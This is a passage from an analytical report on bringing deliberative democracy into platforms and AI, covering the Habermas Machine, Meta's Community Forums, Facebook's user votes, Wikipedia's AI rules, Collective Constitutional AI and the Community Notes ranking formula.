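| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Only the small shift on health care lasted almost in full, and the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. Warmer feelings towards the other party faded in a similar way, so Enríquez and colleagues are wrong to cite this follow-up as evidence that deliberation reduces affective polarisation "with persistent effects".

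Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading does not matter for public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of a mini-public that advises on a single decision. It is less convincing if a company wants to use the result to guide a feed or a chatbot for years, since even the participants may no longer agree with it.

The follow-up did find that participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points in October 2020, compared with 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth hearing.

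That is a large effect for one weekend, and the groups had differed from the start. The share of people with no more than a high-school education was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, the share of homeowners was 9 points higher, and the group's policy views were a third of a point more conservative. The researchers tried to adjust for these differences by using the control group to predict each participant's vote from their starting characteristics. Participants with scores between 3 and 5 were still more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The starting differences therefore probably explain part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

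### An AI mediator

Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine to make deliberation faster and cheaper. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 5,734 people in the United Kingdom used it. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software used these predictions as votes in a simulated election. The members then ranked the statements the software produced, criticised the winner in writing and ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

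The second model is a reward model, like the one used to train a chatbot, but it makes a separate prediction for each person. This keeps a minority's likely objections from being averaged out before the vote.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, another participant who had some training and could earn a bonus. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (an average of 126 words, against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The machine can therefore outperform amateurs, but this result doesn't show how it would compare with professional mediators.

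Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scored 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, as it would if one person in every fifth group switched to the larger side. It did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But groups seemed to converge just as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having any good mediator.

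Tessler and colleagues replicated the main finding in three sets of participants, then in a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. In that last test, there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The researchers called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no experts and no fact-finding, so if participants start out misinformed, the machine's summary may repeat their mistakes. The replications also came from the team that built the system.

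Critics have questioned the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted anyone to steer discussion towards consensus, and cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. The Habermas Machine leaves little room for these relationships because its users never meet.

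The developers reply that a group can endorse a statement that sets out its disagreement fairly. This answers the charge of forced consensus well, but the system still selects for endorsement, so Goodhart's law applies. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues warn that in much larger groups this could produce short, bland statements that nobody objects to. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included opinions that nobody had expressed. They suggest, but had not yet tested, splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten tables at a time, so that people could inspect each stage.

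*Habermolt* (2026), another successor, argues that human attention is now the bottleneck, since participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens without replacing them, because people have to take part to change their minds and become more empathetic. They seem to be right about the kind of deliberation Elster had in mind, because if one AI representative argues the riverside case to another, the uphill resident hears nothing that could change her mind.

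### When discussion makes people more extreme

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each small group came from only one city and discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people's views were generally more extreme, members of the same group differed less, and the two cities were further apart. This was true even of the answers people gave in private.

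Sunstein's explanation has two parts. People like to compare well with those around them, so they shift towards what the group seems to admire. They also hear an unbalanced set of arguments. Suppose there are six good arguments for pinning the parking notice and six for pinning the flood notice. Each uphill resident knows three of the parking arguments and one of the flood arguments, though they don't all know the same ones. If six of them meet, they may come up with all six parking arguments but only two flood arguments, even if everyone is honest and listens carefully. Parking's lead would then grow from two arguments in each resident's mind to four.

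A deliberative poll tries to prevent both effects. Mixed groups, a balanced briefing and a moderator who covers both sides should fill in the missing arguments, and private questionnaires should reduce the pressure to conform. The Colorado result suggests that privacy alone is not enough. The Dallas result is consistent with these measures working in combination, but every group there received all of them, so it can't show which are necessary. Anyone designing a cheaper forum therefore can't tell from Dallas whether they could drop the moderator or let neighbours choose their own groups.

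### Who gets heard?

Confident speakers can dominate even a mixed group. Moderators are the usual remedy, and more than 90% of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But we can't tell from that who talked most. Having people write their opinions separately, as the Habermas Machine does, prevents interruptions but gives an advantage to those who write well. Language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English.

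*Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication* (Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler form of dominance. Powerful groups can decide what counts as a rational argument, and demanding detailed evidence favours positions that people have had years to document. A car owner who brings a spreadsheet may prevail over a tenant who says she lies awake whenever it rains. A briefing can include the tenant's concern only if somebody on the committee has thought of it.

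Organisers also have power over the result, because they choose the proposals and the experts. In Dallas, opinion moved to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy, so one consistent slant probably doesn't explain the changes, but each briefing could have had its own slant. A better test would be to have rival organisers write separate briefings for different groups. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people's opinions followed the political lean of the Habermas Machine's statements and found no significant link. That is reassuring about the software, but the researchers still chose the questions.

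Agreement can hide a minority. Elster says he would have more confidence in a decision if some people had voted against it than if it were unanimous, because people may genuinely change their minds just from seeing which way the majority is going. The Habermas Machine has a mixed record on this. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%. But the members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority. A deliberative poll shows the minority more simply, by publishing how many people ended up on each side.

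On some questions, agreement may be the wrong goal. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that disputes over issues such as abortion often have no principled middle ground. They built a prototype chatbot that argues against the user's position to help people understand their own values rather than persuade them. For such questions, a fair account of the disagreement may be the most useful thing a mini-public can produce.

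### Who counts as the community?

Selection by lot protects large minorities better than small ones. If riverside households make up 30% of the street, a random group of 13 will leave them out about 1% of the time. A minority of 5% will be missing from about half of such groups. An assembly of 100 will almost always include members of that minority, but perhaps only a few, who then have to speak for everyone like them. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, though someone has to decide which groups qualify.

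People can also turn down the invitation. Elster worried that the more effort participation takes, the more it favours the privileged. Random invitations and payment should help, but the gap in education between the Dallas participants and the control group suggests they don't remove the problem.

Drawing lots also requires deciding who is eligible, which statistics can't settle. Konya and colleagues suggest that the right population depends on whom a system affects, so a local government should follow the considered wishes of the people its decisions affect. By that standard, the Dallas event left out some of the people with the most at stake. It invited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in the debate about whether to make them leave the country, although some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A forum would make the same choice if it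 invited only its own members to discuss posts mocking people who live on the next street.

Even a perfectly chosen mini-public leaves out nearly everyone. Stolwijk and colleagues doubt that good discussion in one place will spread to society by itself, and suggest judging each platform by what it contributes to the wider public debate. If 50 residents spend a weekend discussing the question and choose the flood notice, the other residents will not have heard the riverside households speak. They may see only that somebody has overruled the preference they gave in the survey.

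## Where have platforms and AI companies tried deliberation?

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on its rules but gave them no organised way to hear the arguments. Since 2022, Meta has paid for discussions among people chosen to resemble the public, who can only advise the company. Wikipedia's editors both argue and decide, although nobody chose them to represent its readers. AI companies have mostly collected votes and ratings, sometimes calling this deliberation.

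To compare these cases, it helps to know who took part, what they could decide, whether they discussed the question, what they concluded, and what then changed in the product.

### Facebook's votes

Facebook began letting users vote on proposed policy changes in 2009, after a backlash against changes to its terms of use. A proposal went to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments (DW, *Facebook to end user vote*, 2012), and the result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part.

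In the first vote, in April 2009, Facebook users chose between the site's old and new policy documents, both of them long. Only 0.32% of roughly 200 million users voted, and about three-quarters of them preferred the new documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). A binding result needed 60 million votes, or 30% of users, and Facebook got a little over 600,000. It decided to adopt the new documents anyway, as ABC News reported in *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. The company's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said it would lower the threshold (ITPro, *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*), but it was still 30% three years later.

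Turnout fell further in June 2012, when 342,632 of 900 million users (0.04%) voted on another set of changes. Facebook treated the result as advisory (Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012)).

In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. It told users that the system had "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality", according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). This time it emailed more than a billion people about the vote (Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*). ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) gives the final count as 589,141 for keeping the existing rules and 79,731 for the changes. Although 88% of voters wanted to keep the right to vote, fewer than one user in a thousand had voted. The result would have bound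 the company only if turnout had been about 450 times higher, and Facebook ended the votes.

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached the 30% threshold the company had set, but Facebook adopted the result it wanted in 2009 and set aside the one it opposed in December 2012. Researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre" before the results of the later ones were known. According to eWeek, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet.

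Facebook still had a point about quality. The 669,000 people who voted in December 2012 were self-selected, and a random sample of a thousand users would probably have represented users' views better. As in any large referendum, the voters also had little reason to study the documents. The episode shows that hardly anyone votes on a platform's rules under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of what users would have wanted after hearing the arguments.

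### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's later Community Forums avoid both problems by inviting a sample of the public and giving them time to think. Most are deliberative polls, the method used in Dallas, and Meta runs them with the same Stanford laboratory. After a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta held a forum in December 2022 on bullying in virtual reality, with 6,488 people from 32 countries. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* says that Meta had presented the forums as a tool for making decisions about its technologies.

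Meta's October 2023 forum is the most useful example here because it was about chatbots and the organisers published detailed results. *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (Clegg, 2023) announced it as a way to gather feedback on the principles people wanted to see in the technology. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group of 1,108. Participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend.

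Democracy Technologies, a news site about digital participation, sent an observer. Each day's session lasted about three hours. Groups of 8 to 12 people talked by video, then put questions to a panel of six experts. Instead of a human moderator, software introduced the topics, kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had said nothing. This made the forum cheap to run, but some groups sat in silence because speakers did not realise they could end their turn early. Some people also kept their cameras off and never contributed.

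The table shows the percentage of participants who favoured some of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can view and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
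| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users do as they like with chatbots, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Let users do anything legal with chatbots, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |
| Let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without the other person knowing | 35 → 29 | 21 → 18 | 16 → 19 | 26 → 26 |

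The last row concerns the person who is not in the conversation, such as the neighbour who receives the polished reply. A majority in every country opposed hiding such help from that person, and most supported the help if that person knew about it. Deliberation is supposed to supply this kind of judgement, but an ordinary survey could have found it too, since deliberation hardly changed answers to this question in three of the four countries.

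Many other answers also changed only a little. Some of the larger shifts came partly from people forming an opinion for the first time. In the United States, support for the proposal with viewing and deletion rose by 11 points while the share answering "don't know" fell by 8. Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion is still worth having because people kept it after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair, but people may also keep an opinion because the discussion barely tested it.

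The romance questions are a reason to be cautious about quoting any single figure. In Brazil, 78% wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, yet 64% thought users should be free to do anything legal with them, so at least 42% must have favoured both. Even after a weekend's discussion, the mention of romance seems to have influenced people's answers more than the principle of freedom did.

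Chang and colleagues overstate their case when they say the weighted results apply to each country's general population. Only a third of the 16,344 people the polling firm surveyed were interested in taking part, and about four in ten of those it then invited turned up. Weighting can correct for age or education but not for an interest in AI. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, while a Pew Research Center survey that July found that about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The gap may not have distorted the results much, since users and non-users generally held similar views, but non-users were more cautious where they differed.

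### What did Meta do with the answers?

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, that the results shaped some of its most basic design choices. It lists features that notify users about AI activity, its approach to chatbot memory, and a decision to start AI agents with a more neutral style. It also says that participants' concern for vulnerable users informed its product strategy. Meta credits participants in its virtual reality forum with a direct role in adding "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds.

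These are specific claims, but outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have made the same choices anyway. Chatbots that remember past conversations benefit the company as well as users. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users are aware of it. It does not mention that in all four countries even more people favoured also letting users view and delete their history.

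Meta's account also leaves out the result on romance, which would have been a better test because a chatbot that flirts may keep people coming back. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, which relays the report, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and its legal, policy and engineering staff had reportedly approved it. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The forum did not ask specifically about children, and written rules don't show how often such conversations happened. But at least seven in ten participants in each country wanted no romance at all, and a company following their advice could hardly have approved that rule.

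A second chatbot forum, in October 2024, involved 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants supported agents that remember conversations, adapt to local culture and respond to emotional cues in a human-like way. Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* adds that they wanted users to know when an AI was picking up on these cues. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* highlights personalisation and local tailoring and links them to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence", but it names no product that changed as a result of the forum.

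### Six companies and one forum

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a joint forum on AI agents for Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking or buying things. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

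Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of agents doing medical and financial tasks. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy and had to ask for approval before finalising anything. They also preferred an agent that asks about cultural norms to one that guesses them from a user's location or language.

A company that adds an approval step on its own may lose customers to a rival whose agent is quicker, much as the student who is alone in quitting TikTok misses out. A shared forum could avoid this problem, because if all six companies accepted the same finding, none would lose out to the other five. But they made no joint commitment to do so. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored priorities the company already had, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the findings but names no product changes.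 The Stanford laboratory has announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies.

### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's volunteer editors write most of its rules on public discussion pages that anyone can join. For an important change, an editor usually opens a "request for comment", and people argue in writing for about a month. An editor who has not taken part then judges what the consensus is. That editor is supposed to weigh the arguments in light of existing policy, not simply count votes, so a well-supported objection can outweigh several statements of support that give no reasons.

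The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, controls the site's software. In June 2025 it told editors of the English Wikipedia about a planned two-week trial on the mobile site. The trial would let some readers open a short summary above an article. The summaries, written by an AI model from Cohere, would carry a yellow "unverified" label. The aim was to help people who find many articles too long or too technical.

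Editors objected almost at once. Some simply wrote "Yuck", the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* (2025). Others feared that mistakes in the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability at a time when other sites were rushing to add AI text. One editor compared the model to a single contributor known to be unreliable and biased. The feature would put this contributor's text at the top of the page, where nobody else could correct it, although Wikipedia depends on people correcting each other.

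That second objection would hold even if most summaries were accurate and readers loved them. Readers judge whether a summary helped them, but the editors were defending the way of working that produces the articles. Later readers would be worse off if fewer people felt responsible for the text. The Foundation paused the trial before launch, admitted it should have opened the discussion better, and said it had no plans to introduce summaries without involving editors.

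The editors probably protected something of value, but the dispute fell short of careful deliberation. Much of the reaction came within days, and the trial that might have measured the summaries' errors and benefits never ran. No one represented the readers for whom the Foundation had designed the feature. A teenager who gives up on an article about kidney disease, for example, is unlikely to find a page where editors discuss software.

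Over the following months the editors worked out rules for their own use of AI. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to quickly delete pages that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to create new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to help with translation, if a person checks the result. Other language editions set their own rules.

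This is the only case here in which the people who debated a rule could enact it. They also have to clean up bad AI text, so they know the problem well but have their own interest in how the site solves it.

### Writing rules for a chatbot by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a chatbot. Tech Policy Press describes the aim as capturing the public's collective wisdom and values. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups.

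*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles also tended, more than Anthropic's, to describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained two small models in the same way, one on each set of principles. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics it was more likely to recast the question in a positive way, while the other model tended to refuse. These results show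 that a developer can train on principles from the public without an obvious loss of quality, but not that those principles are wiser, since a lower bias score is only one thing a community might want.

Huang and colleagues describe the process as online deliberation, but Polis doesn't let participants reply to each other's statements, so they couldn't ask an author for a reason or suggest a compromise. This mattered for questions that divided people, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. Polis can show that two groups disagree on such a question, but selecting statements for agreement leaves it out of the rules. Researchers also had to merge duplicates and reword the statements for training, so the final text was partly theirs.

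The exercise had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with the long statement by Askell and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of the public's contribution remains.

For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to contested questions and explain their choices. The participants worked separately rather than deliberating together. OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend and found that the two mostly agreed. It turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted several of them.

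OpenAI also said which ideas it was not adopting. Participants were more willing than the company to let a chatbot write political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for adults, saying this needed more work. Both decisions may well be right, and the first protects people outside the conversation. Publishing such decisions is valuable because it lets outsiders see where the company overruled the people it had consulted and judge its reasons.

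In Google DeepMind's STELA study, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held group discussions with members of four communities in the United States: women, African Americans, Latino people and people of South-East Asian origin. Participants discussed a language model's answers to sensitive questions, and the researchers then drew rules from their comments. The discussions brought out reasons and context that a ranking would have missed, such as why the same answer could seem helpful to one group and patronising to another. But the groups were small and did not represent the whole population, and the researchers did not train a model on the rules. STELA involved more discussion than OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies but had less influence on products.

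### Is it only public relations?

The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Case | Who took part | What they could decide | Discussion | What they concluded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook votes, 2009–2012 | Users who chose to vote, at most 0.32% | Policy, but only above 30% turnout | Comments, then a vote | Yes to new rules in 2009; no to ending votes in 2012 | New rules adopted; votes ended |
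| Meta's 2023 forum | 1,545 people in four countries | Nothing; advice only | Yes, over a weekend | Inform users, give them control, no romance | Notifications, memory and a neutral default, according to Meta |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in two countries | Nothing; advice only | Yes | Ask for approval before risky actions | No change named |
| Wikipedia, 2025–2026 | Editors who chose to join in | Rules for articles; influence over software | Yes, in writing | No to AI summaries and AI-written articles | Trial paused; AI writing largely prohibited |
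| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a research model | No, statements and votes | More stress on balance and accessibility | One principle added to Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's study, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | Nothing; advice only | No, separate rankings | Broad agreement with the Model Spec | Some amendments, some refusals |
| STELA, 2024 | Four communities in the US | Nothing; research only | Yes, in groups | Rules for each group's concerns | No product change |

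None of the AI companies published a promise, before consulting the public, to adopt what people recommended. Democracy Technologies confirms that there was no prior agreement on any follow-up to the 2023 forum, and its observer found that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them. Meta's AI and governance teams also chose the topics together with Stanford. Canning Malkin, who studied such projects in Malkin and Alnemr's *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (2024), told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting limits deliberation before anyone has chosen the participants. Participants in the 2023 forum could discuss whether a chatbot should flirt, for example, but none of the proposals covered whether Meta should train chatbots on hearts.

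Critics could also point out that the forums seem to improve the industry's image. After the 2023 weekend, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, including from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The Stanford laboratory continued this work with a July 2026 symposium called *Understanding AI Adoption*, whose topics included the obstacles people face in adopting AI. People may reasonably become less afraid of a technology as they learn about it. But that effect would give a company a motive to hold forums even if it ignored every recommendation.

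On the other hand, a pure publicity exercise would hardly need control groups or a long report that includes unwelcome results. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta published the findings so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Because Meta published them, anyone can compare the vote on romance with what the company did. Meta has also promised to report on the effects of its forums, and the Stanford laboratory planned calls to update past participants. Kris Rose, who works on governance at Meta, called the worry about commitment "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted proof.

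A company can sincerely seek advice without promising to follow it, and governments often promise only to "consider" what a citizens' assembly recommends. But, as Democracy Technologies notes, voters can punish a government that ignores its assembly. Participants in a company's forum have no such power, and most users will never hear that the forum took place.

Meta has shown that it can bind itself to outside decisions. It set up the Oversight Board, a panel that includes lawyers and journalists, and pledged to follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's wider recommendations are only advisory. In 2023, Meta drew criticism for rejecting a recommendation to suspend the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, after he posted threats of violence against opponents. The public could see both the recommendation and Meta's refusal. Meta has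 published no comparable list of the forum proposals it rejected and its reasons, so readers have to find the gaps by comparing its summaries with Stanford's figures.

The evidence suggests that these exercises are more than public relations. Companies seem to use the answers when those answers settle an open design question or support existing plans, but there is little sign that a forum has made any company give up something valuable. Democracy Technologies suggests that a company could commit to a specific response before the next forum begins. Even a promise to answer every proposal publicly, without a promise to accept any, would make it much harder to ignore a result like the one on romance.

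## Can a community's considered judgement be built into a running system?

Meta's 2023 forum took a weekend to consider 38 proposals. A large feed or chatbot makes millions of choices an hour, and no panel could review more than a tiny fraction of them. For considered judgement to affect the rest, software has to apply it.

Designers have proposed three ways to build a community's considered judgement into a running system. A panel can deliberate, and a model can then extend its judgements to cases the panel didn't consider. A ranking rule can favour whatever people on opposing sides both approve of. Or developers can train a language model on a community's ratings to write things the community as a whole would accept. Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, uses the second method and, increasingly, the third. Of the systems that try to do this, Community Notes has by far the most evidence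 behind it.

### Extending a panel's judgements

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that small groups of users deliberate about a feed's aims and that the platform apply their conclusions to everyone. Predictions of long-term value would have to rest on wishes people have actually expressed. The institute leaves the details to the platforms.

On the neighbourhood forum, 50 residents chosen by lot might spend a weekend hearing from both ends of the street, then mark 500 old posts as useful to the street or not. A model would learn to predict their verdict on new posts, and the forum would add the prediction to its formula:

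Score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + w × P(panel approves)

If the model gives the parking quarrel 0.1 and the flood notice 0.9, the notice ranks above the quarrel once w exceeds about 0.94. The panel would need a say in w too, because an owner who set it at 0.1 could claim to be following the panel while changing almost nothing.

A model can match the panel's decisions on most posts and still promote mainly posts the panel would have rejected. Suppose the panel would promote only 50 of 1,000 new posts, and the model classifies 90% of both groups correctly. It will promote 45 of those 50 posts and 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the posts it promotes will be mistakes.

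The model also learns verdicts without the reasons behind them. If the panel valued the flood notice because the rainy season was about to start, the model may learn only that the panel likes posts about floods, and promote them all year. The panel's views may also change, as most did within ten months of the Dallas weekend. New panels could catch both problems by regularly judging a sample of what the model promotes, though this would add to the cost.

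### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, relies on volunteers rather than a panel. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful.

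In the pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". This left the system open to any group that turned up in large numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that Twitter adopted instead:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a global average, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater term, which shows how generous rater u is.
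- i_n is the note term, which shows how helpful people find note n after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

The software fits the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who tend to rate notes alike end up close together on the line. The fitting also penalises large values, and the penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints. When a note is popular with one side, the software therefore attributes as much of the approval as it can to shared viewpoint, and only the remainder goes into i_n.

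That is why X uses the note term, i_n, to choose which notes to show. An ordinary recommender would use f_u × f_n to give each person the notes that suit them. Community Notes doesn't use that product to choose notes, and shows everyone those whose i_n is at least 0.40. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give a second basic condition, that f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

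Suppose 100 raters from each side judge two notes. For the last two rows of the table, assume that the raters' viewpoints are +0.5 and −0.5, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the first side | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Approval on the second side | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Simple vote | 45% | 40% |
| Approval on the less friendly side | 0% | 40% |
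| Viewpoint of the note, f_n | 0.9 | 0 |
| Note term, i_n | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but note B wins under the simplest bridging rule, which scores each note by its approval on the less friendly side. X's formula also favours B, but less directly. For A, it predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.9 on the first side and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0 on the second, which matches the ratings. A's note term is slightly higher than B's, because with equal numbers on each side the viewpoint effects cancel out and leave the plain average. But A's viewpoint of 0.9 is far outside the permitted range, while B's is in the middle.

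X would show neither note, because both note terms are below 0.40. With these numbers, a note needs an average of 60% approval across the two sides. Unanimous support from one side alone would give a note term of only 0.30.

The note term makes more difference when one side has more raters than the other. If only five people from the second side had rated note A, 90 of 105 raters (86%) would have approved it, enough to pass the pilot's 84% rule. But its note term would still be about 0.25.

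Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the formula in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw the notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. In a later survey, which included lower-scoring notes, the figure for the formula was 26%. Republicans in particular found the notes it selected more helpful than those selected by the simpler rules.

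### How accurate, fast and complete are the notes?

The best accuracy figure is reassuring, but it covers only notes about COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of these notes were judged entirely accurate. Vaccine notes can be checked against a large medical literature, but many political claims have no comparable literature. The study was also done before X let AI systems write notes.

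In Twitter's own experiments, notes also made people 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. But Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cite a finding that anger in replies rises by 13% once a note appears. A note can therefore serve a community's goal of accurate shared knowledge while harming its goal of civil relations.

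Most proposed notes never appear, and those that do tend to appear late. Mohammadi and colleagues examined 1.6 million notes from the first four years, up to January 2025. X displayed 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever had one displayed. X displayed none of the 90 notes proposed for a Donald Trump post with his police mugshot. Delay matters because most people see a post early on. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

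Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed data up to June 2026 and found that X had displayed 10.85% of notes with at least five ratings. This excludes notes with fewer ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show that the system has improved. The rate varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Share of notes that X displayed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
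| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

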